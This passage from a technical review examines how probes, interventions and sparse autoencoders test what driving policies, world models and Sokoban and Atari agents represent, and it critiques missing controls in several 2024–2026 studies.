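where z is the latent state, w holds one weight for each number in z, and b is a constant. If it works well, the quantity changes steadily along one direction in the latent space. A nonlinear probe, usually a small neural network, can also find information in a more tangled form. Its success is harder to interpret, because it can do calculations of its own. From the positions of two cars, it could work out the gap between them even if the network under study never did.

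For quantities such as distance, the usual score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

calculated on the test frames, where ȳ is the average of the true values y. R² is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for a probe that always guesses the average, and negative for one that does worse than that. For yes-or-no questions, a common score is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hazardous frame gets a higher score from the probe than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

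These scores mean little without comparisons. A probe on the raw inputs shows how much was readable before the network processed them. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this comparison for policies without a world model. A probe on the same network with random weights helps show how much is due to training, since even an untrained network passes on much of its input. Researchers also shuffle the labels across frames, which should reduce the score to chance. If the score stays high, it reflects something other than the latent states, such as the rarity of hazards.

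### A probe that reads the brake pedal

A probe can pass these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recorded frames contain a hazard. The driver brakes in 90 of those, and also in 60 of the 900 safe frames, for instance before a bend. A "hazard" probe that detects only whether the car is braking would correctly classify the 90 hazardous frames with braking and the 840 safe frames without it, giving an accuracy of 93% and an AUC of about 0.92.

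The probe's 93% accuracy is only slightly better than the 90% that a probe would get by never reporting a hazard. The AUC is also high, and the rarity of hazards does not inflate it. Shuffling the labels would not reveal whether the probe was detecting braking instead of hazards, because the two occur together. A probe trained on the raw inputs would help a little if those inputs include the brake, as SAFER's do. It would also reach 93%, which would show that the network had added nothing, but not that both probes were detecting braking rather than traffic.

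Researchers can fix this by testing the probe on frames from before the driver reacts. If the test set contains 100 frames in which a hazard is visible but the driver has not yet braked, and 900 safe frames without braking, the brake-reading probe finds none of the hazards and its AUC drops to 0.5. Its accuracy is still 90%, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy could miss that the probe had failed completely.

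Even a good probe may score lower on these early frames because the hazard is usually farther away before the driver reacts, so the frames should be matched for distance. The latent state may also contain a decision to brake before the brake moves, especially if its encoder comes from a policy, as SAFER's does. Recordings of bad drivers help with both problems because they include nearby hazards that the driver didn't brake for.

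*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, gives this kind of mistake as one reason an accurate probe does not reveal what causes a network's behaviour. It also warns that even when a probe reads the right quantity, later layers may never use that information.

### Ball and paddle positions in Atari world models

Video games are convenient for testing probes because the game's memory supplies exact labels. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong. In both games, the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. IRIS compresses each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next tokens with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise.

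Zhang collected 10,000 frames from each game and fitted linear and nonlinear probes to every layer. For Breakout, the best layers gave these R² values:

| Source of the states | Ball, horizontal | Ball, vertical | Paddle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| IRIS, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DIAMOND, linear probe | 0.81 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
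| DIAMOND, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Raw pixels | −1.31 | −0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Random network | −1.21 | −1.22 | −1.14 | −1.18 |
| Shuffled labels | −0.51 | −0.49 | −0.53 | −0.52 |

In Pong, which has no bricks, linear probes read the ball's position with an R² of 0.97 from IRIS and 0.98 from DIAMOND.

Probes can read the paddle and the game score just as well from raw pixels as from the latent states, so the near-perfect probe results for these don't show what the world models learned. The ball's horizontal position is better evidence, because the same kind of probe failed to read it from the pixels.

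However, the scores in the failed comparisons look too low. A probe that always guessed the average would score about 0, not −1.31. This suggests that the probes fitted noise in their training frames, which is easy to do when a 64-by-64 image contains at least 4,096 numbers and each probe learns from 8,000 frames. Probes with a stronger penalty on large weights might predict better from the pixels, which would narrow the gap.

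The ball's position also seems to come mostly from compressing the image, not from learning how the game evolves. In IRIS, the part that turns images into tokens gives an R² of 0.83 for the horizontal position, and the transformer that predicts the future raises it only to 0.85. Zhang did not probe the ball's speed or direction, which a player needs to predict where it will go. In driving, this would be like knowing where a cyclist is but not where the cyclist is heading.

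It is useful to fit both linear and nonlinear probes because a linear probe alone can miss information. At one of DIAMOND's later layers, the linear probe scores −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout and the nonlinear probe scores 0.91, so the layer encodes the position, but not linearly.

### Testing whether a network uses what it encodes

Zhang also changed the latent states to test whether IRIS uses the information. At a layer halfway through the transformer, the intervention was

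h′ = h + α ŵ,

where h is the original state, ŵ is the linear probe's direction scaled to length one, and α sets the size of the push. Larger pushes changed the predicted tokens more, with a correlation of at least 0.96 for every quantity. Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these quantities.

The experiment doesn't establish that, because pushing a state further in almost any direction tends to change the output more. Zhang's measure also captures only how much the predictions changed, so a ball that moved to the right and a garbled image could get the same score. At α = 40, the pushes along the ball's directions changed the predictions by only 0.002 on this measure, compared with 0.033 for the paddle.

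The missing control is a push of the same length in a random direction. IRIS's transformer states have 256 dimensions, and in a space that large a random direction is nearly at right angles to the probe's, with an average overlap of about 5%, so a random push barely changes the quantity of interest. If it still changes the predictions as much as a push in the probe's direction does, the network is only reacting to an unfamiliar state.

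Interpretability research on language models already uses such controls. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) scales random directions to the same length as the real intervention. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) adds a direction from a probe trained on shuffled labels, to check whether any probe fitted to these states would produce an influential direction. *Uncovering and Shaping the Latent Representation of 3D Scene Topology* (2026) uses a random direction with everything the probe can read removed.

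Another method avoids artificial pushes by replacing part of a state with the corresponding part from a different input. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) does this with birth years in the language model Llama-2-7B. It takes a prompt about someone born in the 1920s and replaces the state's component along one direction with the component from a prompt about someone born in the 1980s. If the model uses this direction for birth years, its predicted decade should move towards the 1980s. Probes fitted without a penalty on large weights tended to favour directions that the model does not use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) similarly reports that many of the features that deception probes relied on most did not drive the model's behaviour.

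World models allow a stricter test, because editing the state should change the whole predicted future. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, trained a network with a latent state of 192 numbers to predict the motion of two colliding discs. They edited the state once, to change one disc's speed along one axis, and let the model predict the next 12 steps by itself. The predicted paths had to match the simulator's after the same change, and the edit had to do better than no edit, a random edit and an edit meant for a different target.

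Edits to speed passed, using only four directions in the latent space. Edits to position failed the checks that only the target had changed. The model's training included sudden changes in speed, so a model trained only on ordinary motion might do worse. An equivalent test for a driving agent would be to edit the speed of an approaching car in the latent state and check whether the model predicts the right collision or near miss.

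### Hazards in imagined traffic

*SafeDriveVLA* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, different from SafeDrive, that drives from a camera image and written instructions. Its world model predicts latent states up to 2.5 seconds ahead. Each latent state combines two frames a quarter of a second apart to capture motion.

One study trained a probe to recognise hazards from the latent states of real CARLA frames, using a hazard label stored with the expert's recordings. It then applied the probe, without retraining, to 5,095 clips that start without a hazard. For each clip, the probe read the present state, the state the world model imagined for a later moment, and the state computed from the real frames at that later moment. The probe's performance on the present state is a baseline that assumes nothing changes, and its performance on the real future state shows how well it could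 do if the world model were perfect.

| Seconds ahead | AUC, present state | AUC, imagined state | AUC, real future state | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 49% |
| 1.5 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 78% |
| 2.0 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 62% |
| 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 53% |

The imagined states therefore recover between 49% and 78% of the gap between the present and the real future, but that gap is small. Even with the real future frames, the probe ranks a hazardous clip above a safe one at most 79% of the time. Either the latent states encode these hazards poorly or the probe reads them poorly, and a better world model would not fix either problem.

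A version of the brake-pedal problem also arises here. The world model needs the ego vehicle's actions to imagine the future, and Xie and colleagues supplied the actions the expert actually took. If the expert braked for a pedestrian after one second, the world model received that braking as an input. The imagined state could then look hazardous because the car slows down, even if the model predicted nothing about the pedestrian.

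Xie and colleagues did test other actions, but for a different purpose. Two seconds ahead, the average distance between the imagined and the real state was 0.45 with the expert's actions, 0.52 with all motion set to zero, and 0.47 with the steering reversed and made ten times stronger. The predictions therefore depend on the actions, but change surprisingly little for such extreme steering. Xie and colleagues did not report how well the probe detected hazards in these altered rollouts. Repeating the test with a constant speed would show how well the probe can forecast hazards without the expert's reaction. Predicting the hazard label from the expert's actions alone would be a simpler check.

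Qu and colleagues examined SAFER's imagined states with a "scene-factor head", a small network that estimates from a state whether there is a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian near the path, and what colour the traffic light is. They compared its output for the state imagined 1.6 seconds ahead with the scene recorded at that moment. As a baseline, they used the head's output for the present state as the prediction for 1.6 seconds later.

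In 400 randomly chosen windows of driving, copying did about as well as imagining, because little changes in 1.6 seconds. For pedestrians, copying was right 98.3% of the time and the imagined state 98.0%. Qu and colleagues therefore also selected 150 windows for each factor in which it did change:

| Change within 1.6 seconds | Correct from the imagined state | Correct from copying the present |
|---|---|---|
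| Traffic light changes colour | 76.7% | 2.7% |
| Pedestrian comes near the path | 56.7% | 51.3% |
| Vehicle ahead appears or leaves | 49.3% | 30.0% |

The traffic-light result is strong, but the pedestrian result is weaker than it looks. The true state changes in every one of these windows, so copying a correct reading of the present should score 0%. Copying scored 51.3%, which means that in about half the windows the head's output already placed a pedestrian near the path when the label had none. Many of these pedestrians were probably just outside the distance that counts as near. Imagining the future added only eight correct answers in 150 windows, which could easily be chance.

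SAFER's world model also received the recorded driver's later actions, so a driver moving off could have revealed that the light was green. This can't explain one example, in which the imagined light turns green after 0.9 seconds, exactly when the real one did and before the driver could have reacted. But the table's figures come from 1.6 seconds ahead, by which time many drivers would have responded. The windows also come from SAFER's training data, so the 77% figure may be lower at junctions outside that data.

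### How much of this the models learned unprompted

Qu and colleagues trained SAFER's scene-factor head together with the world model, so it was not a probe in the strict sense. Its errors helped to shape the latent states, so the model was directly trained to encode traffic lights and pedestrians. The results show that the latent states can hold this information, but not that they would have held it without this training. The planner never uses the head, so decoding pedestrians from the latent states doesn't show that the planner takes pedestrians into account.

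Even without the head, SAFER's training would still encourage its world model to encode this information. The model also learns to predict the desired speed, which falls near vehicles, pedestrians and red lights, and its encoder started as a copy of Roach's. Qu and colleagues dropped the head in the second stage of training but examined only the first-stage model. Fitting a new probe to the finished, frozen model would show whether the information lasted. Testing what a model learns without this encouragement would require training one without any of the head, the desired speed or Roach's encoder.

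RepresentNav, a robot navigation system, comes closer to that. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I Need, Dream What I Want*, trained it to predict the latent state of a scene up to 1.6 seconds ahead before choosing a path. They decoded a three-dimensional map of occupied space from a single predicted state, although the training used no such maps. The decoded map was more accurate than one made by standard pretrained vision networks from the real future image.

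This information came partly from RepresentNav's inputs, because it builds its latent states from the features of three pretrained networks, one of which estimates depth. The distance to each surface provides much of the information needed for an occupancy map. Still, training on navigation and prediction kept that information in RepresentNav's compact state, even though the model wasn't explicitly trained to keep it. The scene-factor head can't show the same for SAFER.

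A quantity can also be readable simply because the network compresses its data well. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) tested for this in *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, using a network that generates lane changes for testing driving systems. The network was trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres on German motorways and encodes each as ten numbers. Mammen and colleagues probed these numbers for twelve physical quantities, a method they call latent-physical probing.

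Linear probes recovered the vehicle's starting and final speeds and sideways positions from the latent states with R² values of at least 0.94. For the durations of the manoeuvre's phases, linear probes reached an R² of only 0.11 or less, while nonlinear probes reached 0.46 to 0.66. Probes given random vectors instead of the latent states scored about 0. The same cut-in can be harmless or dangerous depending on when it happens, and a researcher who used only linear probes might have concluded that the network did not encode timing.

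Mammen and colleagues compared the network with principal component analysis, a statistical method that compresses data without learning anything about driving. For each quantity, they looked for the single number in each compressed description that best predicted it. The network did better for the starting sideways position, with an R² of 0.76 against 0.68, but principal component analysis did better for the change in speed, with 0.77 against 0.50. Being able to read speed from a network's compressed description is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned how vehicles move.

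They also varied each of the ten numbers. Four had a clear and consistent effect on at least one physical quantity in the generated manoeuvre, and the other six had little or no effect. Doubling a change often did not double its effect. Even with readable speeds and positions, the generated motion was not always realistic. For vehicles cutting across several lanes to the left, 98.3% of the recorded manoeuvres stayed within a limit on sudden sideways movement, compared with 76.6% of the generated ones.

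The generator describes one vehicle's manoeuvre and does not control a car, so these results are not direct evidence about hazards. But the comparison with ordinary compression would be just as useful for SAFER or SafeDriveVLA, and neither study includes it.

### Readable hazards that do not change the driving

A hazard may have little effect on the driving even when a probe can detect it almost perfectly. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) detected an obstacle from a driving policy's internal states with an AUC of 0.998, yet the policy planned paths into the obstacle in every scene where it was 8 to 12 metres away.

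RepresentNav shows a milder version of the problem. Imagining the future reduced its collisions by a quarter, so its predictions do seem to help. But despite the detailed map in its latent state, its collision rate was 11.9% when it followed a person through a crowd using one camera, compared with 4.7% for an earlier system, TrackVLA++. RepresentNav also kept track of the person much more of the time, which may have given it more chances to hit someone.

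Xie and colleagues tested more directly whether a driving system uses imagined states, by training SafeDriveVLA with and without them. While driving, the system converts each instruction into one of six standard manoeuvres. It then predicts the states that would follow from an average version of that manoeuvre, rather than from the expert's actions. The average version is the same whatever the traffic. The driving network receives these imagined states and determines whether to obey the instruction, obey it cautiously or override it.

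Adding the imagined states barely changed safety. On 150 routes with dangerous instructions, collisions fell from 40 to 38, and the overall driving score fell from 87.3 to 85.9. The system improved much more on roads with no traffic and only green lights, where it carried out 83.0% of instructions, up from 59.8%. Xie and colleagues argue that the system had been too cautious, and that imagining the manoeuvre helps it detect when an instruction is safe to follow.

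The imagined states may also have helped simply because they depend on which manoeuvre the system imagines, and so repeat the instruction in a form that may be easier for the driving network to follow. That would fit the lane-change results, where success rose from 15% to 64% for changes to the left and from 24% to 72% for changes to the right. Xie and colleagues also tried imagining a continuation of the car's recent motion, which worked less well, but this removes both the repeated instruction and the forecast. Giving the network an imagined state for the same manoeuvre in a different scene would separate the two explanations. If the system drove just as well, it would be using the instruction and not the predicted traffic.

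## What policies without an explicit world model represent, and what altering it does

A policy like GIGAFLOW's avoids collisions very reliably without being trained to predict what will happen next. It may have learned to predict traffic because predictions help it earn reward, or it may have learned good reactions to many situations. These two possibilities would be hard to distinguish on familiar roads, but in an unfamiliar situation, predicting traffic is more likely to work than relying on memorised reactions.

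The clearest tests so far, with both probes and interventions, come from a puzzle game.

### Plans in a network that plays Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from reward over 250 million moves, without a world model. Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The network updates this memory three times before every move.

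Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". A probe that uses only the 32 numbers for one square can do little computation of its own, yet these probes did far better than probes trained directly on the board. Together, the predictions trace routes for the player and the boxes. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the predictions came closer to what the player later did.

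To alter the plan, they added the probe's direction w for a chosen answer to the state g of a square:

g′ = g + w.

The researchers built levels with one short and one long solution. They added the vector for "never" to the network's activations at the squares along the short route, and the vector for moving along the long route at its start. The intervention counted as a success if the player then solved the level the long way. As a control, they repeated it with random vectors of similar length.

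| Layer altered | Player takes the longer walk: probe's direction | Random direction | Box takes the longer route: probe's direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The probe's directions worked much better than random ones. The random directions still succeeded in about 30% of levels in most rows, and some did far better than others. They may succeed this often because the levels have only two obvious solutions, so a disturbance that steers the player off the short route tends to send it along the long one. The 200 levels of each kind also come from only 25 designs, rotated and mirrored.

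Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran a harder test on a network of the same type, using levels that require long plans. Instead of adding a fixed amount, they moved the state h just far enough for the probe's reading to reach a target α:

h′ = h + max(0, α − p·h) p / ‖p‖².

Here p is the probe's direction, and a reading already above α stays unchanged. The researchers then counted how often the player's behaviour followed the altered reading. The table also gives each probe's F1 score, which combines the share of its positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 100.

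| What the probe reads | F1 score | Edits that changed behaviour as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the player will move | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The network rarely pushed a box where it would obviously get stuck, regardless of the edit. For boxes, the last column therefore counts a success if any of the three alternative directions worked without trapping the box.

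Only the box directions had a strong effect, although two of the other probes scored above 70. The player's moves may follow from the plan for the boxes, in which case there would be little need for the network to represent them separately.

Bush and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, because altering the player's directions worked at least 90% of the time. But their levels were simple, and they altered a whole route at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues altered only the square that the player, box or target occupied at that moment, and they suspect that the other squares still held the old plan. When they stopped editing, the network usually returned to a better plan. A weak effect can therefore mean either that the network doesn't use the information or that the edit changed only part of it.

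The two groups also differ on whether the network searches. Bush and colleagues show examples of the network extending routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and dropping a route that turns out to be blocked. They interpret this as a search that evaluates plans. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for an estimate of each plan's value and found none. They conclude, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value, which is how SAFER's planner works.

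Sokoban also leaves out much of what makes traffic difficult. Nothing on the board moves unless the player moves it, so the network has time to revise its plan. It often moves the player in circles early in a level, and its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. When a van pulls out of a side road, a driver has to predict what someone else will do and has no time to delay.

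### What driving policies predict about other cars

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* looks for predictions of other people's driving. The researchers, in Gwangju and New York, examined three networks that use Waymo's recordings of real traffic:

- an imitation policy, which learned to copy the recorded drivers from up to 80,000 scenes
- a reinforcement-learning policy, which practised in up to 10,000 simulated scenes and builds on the self-play method of *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, where collisions carry a penalty
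- SMART, which learned to predict how all the vehicles in a scene will move.

SMART is a weaker test of whether prediction arises by itself, because prediction is its training task.

The researchers divided the area within 50 metres of the ego vehicle into 64 cells, each 12.5 metres across. They trained linear probes to predict which cell another vehicle would occupy in 1, 2, 3 or 4 seconds, and compared each probe with one trained on the policy's raw inputs.

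In the imitation policy, the probes averaged an F1 score below 10 out of 100 across the cells, even with the most training data. The same kind of probe scored above 50 for the ego vehicle's own future position, so the policy represents where it is going much more clearly than where others are going. The policy's advantage over the raw inputs also shrank from about 6 points at one second to less than 2 at four seconds.

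The results for the reinforcement-learning policy are more surprising:

| Training scenes | Collision rate with vehicles | Probe's F1 advantage over raw inputs, 1 s ahead | 4 s ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1% | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 6.0% | 7.3 | 6.8 |
| 5,000 | 4.0% | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.3% | 5.6 | −0.8 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 scenes, the collision rate fell by more than half, but the probes' advantage over the raw inputs in predicting four seconds ahead disappeared. The policy may have learned to drive safely by reacting to the near future. Alternatively, traffic may have become easier to predict from the raw inputs because every car ran the same well-trained policy, which left the probes less to add.

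With more data, the policies' states became more informative about vehicles that would be close to the ego vehicle than about distant ones. But they still did not clearly distinguish approaching vehicles from those moving away.

For each cell, the researchers also compared the probe's average output w in a short window before a collision with its average a over whole episodes, using (w − a) / a. If the policy predicted the collision early, this signal should rise around the other vehicle several seconds before impact. In the imitation policy, it stayed weak and spread out until the last second, when it became concentrated close to the ego vehicle. The reinforcement-learning policy showed a similar pattern, but it crashed so rarely that many cells had too little data.

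The researchers conclude that the signal comes too late to avoid the crash, but that depends on the car's speed. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in just over six metres, while a stationary obstacle one second ahead is ten metres away. Above 16 m/s, the same braking would not stop the car in time.

The sample also contains only collisions. If a policy predicted a collision three seconds ahead and avoided it by braking, the scene is missing from the analysis. The late signal may explain the crashes, but it is weak evidence of how the policy avoided other collisions. Taking the same measurement in near misses would show whether the signal appears earlier in them than in crashes.

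In another test, the researchers removed other vehicles at random from 10,000 scenes. When the ego vehicle was alone, both policies left the road more often and made less progress towards their goals, even though an empty road should be easier to drive on. More training data reduced the problem. The researchers take this as a sign that the policies partly rely on other cars in the wrong way. For example, a policy could use the cars around it as a clue to where the road goes. Empty roads are also rare in the training data, so the policies may perform poorly on them because they are unfamiliar.

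### Giving a policy a different prediction

Next, the researchers changed what the policy represented about another vehicle and checked whether the ego vehicle's plan changed too. At an early layer, each vehicle o has its own state gₒ of 128 numbers. The intervention was

g′ₒ = gₒ + (α / |S|) Σₛ wₗˢ.

Here wₗˢ is the probe's direction for "this vehicle will be in cell l at future time s", the sum runs over the |S| future times, and α sets the strength. The rest of the network then ran as usual, and a second probe read the ego vehicle's plan from a later layer.

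In some scenes, the researchers imposed a new prediction, for instance that the other car would cross the ego vehicle's path. In others, they replaced a wrong prediction with the correct one. The table shows how often the decoded plan changed as they expected:

| Network | New prediction imposed | Wrong prediction corrected | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy | 28 of 43 | 8 of 16 | 36 of 59 (61%) |
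| Reinforcement-learning policy | 32 of 53 | 5 of 5 | 37 of 58 (64%) |
| SMART | 33 of 51 | 7 of 13 | 40 of 64 (63%) |

The imitation policy's plan usually changed when the expected response was a different route (20 of 23 cases) or slowing down (4 of 5), but rarely when it was speeding up (4 of 15). The reinforcement-learning policy's plan changed at more similar rates across the three, in 12 of 21 route cases, 9 of 16 slowdown cases and 11 of 16 speed-up cases.

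So information about other vehicles does seem to influence the plan. It is less clear how much of the 61% to 64% is due to the content of the prediction, because the researchers give no success rate for a control. In the few examples they show with random labels, the plan stayed the same in some and became a zigzag in one, so a disturbance without the right content can also change the plan.

The directions are another difficulty because they come from probes that predict other vehicles' positions poorly in the imitation policy. A car's present position is a good guide to its position one second later, especially when the cells are 12.5 metres wide. Adding the direction for a future position may therefore work mainly by shifting the car's present position in the policy's state. The ego vehicle's plan would then change because another car already seems to be in the way, which requires no prediction.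 To separate the two explanations, one could remove everything that a present-position probe can read from the directions and repeat the intervention.

Finally, the car never carried out the altered plans. The second probe read them from the network, and its readings are imperfect too. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the car would have braked, or whether braking would have prevented a collision.

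### Finding features without choosing them first

A probe can find only what the researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead splits a network's states into parts without labels. It learns a list of directions d₁, d₂, …, called features, and approximates each state x as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping most of the weights z at zero. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for one recognisable thing, such as a car ahead. They name the features afterwards, usually by looking at the scenes in which each one is strongest.

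Researchers can then alter one feature at a time. Steering raises or lowers the feature's weight. Activation patching replaces the weight with one from elsewhere, such as its average over many scenes, and measures how much the output changes. *Words in Motion* (Tas and Wagner, 2025) combined probes with sparse autoencoders to interpret and control a vehicle's motion, according to *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*. Two studies from 2026 apply the method to end-to-end driving networks, which turn camera images into a planned path.

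Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, examined GTRS, a network that scores many candidate paths. It has separate outputs for collisions, staying on the drivable area, traffic lights, progress and other parts of the NAVSIM score, so safety was an explicit part of its training. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 256 features on the state that GTRS computes for each path just before scoring it.

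To find out which features matter for which output, they used patching. For each feature i and output f, they calculated

I = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its mean)|.

The features with the largest effects on an output form its "circuit". Several features that respond to a car ahead influence every output, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that GTRS learned to associate a car stopped ahead with a red light. That shortcut would work in most recorded scenes but could fail at a red light with no other cars.

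The same features in the circuit had a much stronger effect on the collision outputs for paths that would hit the car ahead than for the safe paths that GTRS normally chooses. This is evidence that the network connects the car ahead with the consequences of a particular path, although it learned to do so from collision scores.

In iPad, the other network in the study, removing the rear camera's image left the features unchanged, so a vehicle approaching from behind could not affect the driving through that camera.

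Motzkus and Bernhard then set three features to zero in every scene. They chose one because it negatively influenced several outputs, and the other two because they correlated closely with it. The no-collision score rose from 0.918 to 0.972, and the score for staying on the drivable area from 0.746 to 0.875. The overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593, above the 0.524 that GTRS scored without an autoencoder. Progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538.

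A network that makes less progress has fewer chances to hit anything, so the edit may have made GTRS more cautious in general without correcting any mistake about hazards. A fair test would compare the edited network with a GTRS whose weight on progress has been reduced until it drives equally far. There is also no comparison with zeroing three random features, which matters because the score is sensitive to the choice of autoencoder. Five autoencoders of the same type, with no features removed, scored between 0.418 and 0.552. None reached 0.593, but the spread is larger than the gain from the edit.

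### Steering a network towards the brake

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) built a smaller network that uses one front camera, the car's recent motion, and an instruction to go left, right or straight. It proposes 50 five-second paths and picks the one it predicts will be closest to what a human driver would do. Its training included no collision penalty, so any caution comes from human examples.

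Gagvani and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 features on the state from which the network generates its paths. Groups of features that tend to be active together matched the driving instruction in 98.3% of scenes. A close match is unsurprising, because the instruction is one of the network's inputs. To measure how much the features depend on the camera, the researchers ran the network on 9,000 images, pairing each with every combination of three instructions and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14% of the variation in the features, and for another 19% in combination with the other inputs. The instruction and the car's own motion accounted for the remaining two-thirds without the image.

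They steered one feature at a time:

z′ᵢ = max(0, zᵢ + α sᵢ),

where sᵢ reflects how much the feature normally varies and α goes up to 2. The strongest braking feature, number 137, raised planned braking by 0.72 standard deviations on average. Braking increased in all 64 test scenes, which were the ones where the feature was naturally most active. Gagvani and colleagues picked it as the best of 340 features using the same scenes, so its effect is probably somewhat overstated, for the same reason that a planner's highest-scoring plan tends to be overrated.

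Raising feature 137 can cause braking, but this doesn't show what the feature represents. It may encode speed rather than hazard, since it belongs to a group that is most active when the car is driving fast and straight. Raising it would then make the network plan as if the car were going faster than it is.

To connect the features with actual hazards, Gagvani and colleagues used an image generator to turn green lights red and add stop signs or pedestrians to the camera images, while keeping the car's motion and instruction the same. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to stopping. If the model uses a feature to brake for such a hazard, the edited image should activate that feature, and artificially increasing its activation should increase braking.

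The two effects had the expected signs in only 61% of cases, compared with about 50% by chance. Their correlation was 0.17, so one explains about 3% of the variation in the other. Some of the edits were poor, including one in which the generator also deleted parked cars, and this would weaken the relationship. Still, the network responds to red lights mostly through something that these single-feature tests did not capture, such as combinations of features.

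Gagvani and colleagues also measured how each feature's activity correlates with the planned path in normal driving, and whether raising the feature changes the path in the same direction. The directions agreed for 57% of the features for braking, but for only 40% for the sharpness of the planned curve. So a feature that accompanies sharper curves in normal driving was more likely than not to make the path straighter when raised. This is direct evidence that correlations, which are all a probe measures, are an unreliable guide to what a feature does.

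### What a successful intervention proves

If increasing a feature labelled "pedestrian" makes the car brake, while random changes of the same size have no effect, then the later layers must respond specifically to that feature's direction. Of the interventions described here, those on the Sokoban network come closest to meeting this standard.

The direction's label can still be wrong, as it was for the probe that detected the brake pedal. Comparing the direction with directions for crossings, low speed or braking is a stricter control than comparing it with random directions.

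Raising a feature also doesn't show that the network relies on it in normal driving. The edit may put the network in a state that never occurs on the road, and its response may be equally unusual. Removing the feature in scenes with real pedestrians tests reliance more directly. But if several features carry the same information, as they do for the car ahead in GTRS, removing one may change little even though the network depends on them as a group.

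Changing a driving agent's plan does not necessarily prevent a collision. The agent decides again a fraction of a second later, and an unedited decision can undo the edited one, just as the Sokoban network returned to its original plan. None of these driving interventions has yet changed what a car encountered next. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* reads the altered plan with a probe, Motzkus and Bernhard score planned paths on recorded scenes, and Gagvani and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is entirely open-loop.

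Even a closed-loop success would not show that a policy contains a world model in the sense used for SAFER. The policy could brake whenever it represents another car in its path, without comparing the outcomes of braking and not braking. To establish that it makes this comparison, researchers would have to show that the network represents the outcomes of actions it does not take, and that changing one of those representations changes its choice.

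### Changing the scene instead of the network

Researchers can avoid putting the network into unnatural internal states by changing only its input. But the altered scene has to be realistic, or the network may react to how unusual the scene is, as the policies on empty roads may have done.

Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, used CARLA to make sets of images that differ in only one respect: whether a pedestrian is present, how many there are, which side of the road they are on, or which way they are walking. They made similar sets with traffic barrels, bicycles and a truck's indicator lights. They then asked vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text, a question about each image. The six versions they tested are small enough to run on a computer in a car, with fewer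 than four billion parameters each, and one had extra training on driving scenes.

Linear probes could detect a pedestrian's presence in layers from the middle of the image encoder to the end of the model. They mostly could not detect the pedestrian's walking direction, which often determines whether the pedestrian will step into the road. At short distances, they could sometimes detect it when given separate averages for the left and right halves of the image.

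All the readings got worse as distance increased from 5 to 50 metres, partly because of the camera. At 50 metres, a pedestrian half a metre wide covers only about 10 pixels of the image's 1,920-pixel width. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so the pedestrian may already matter to how the car should drive.

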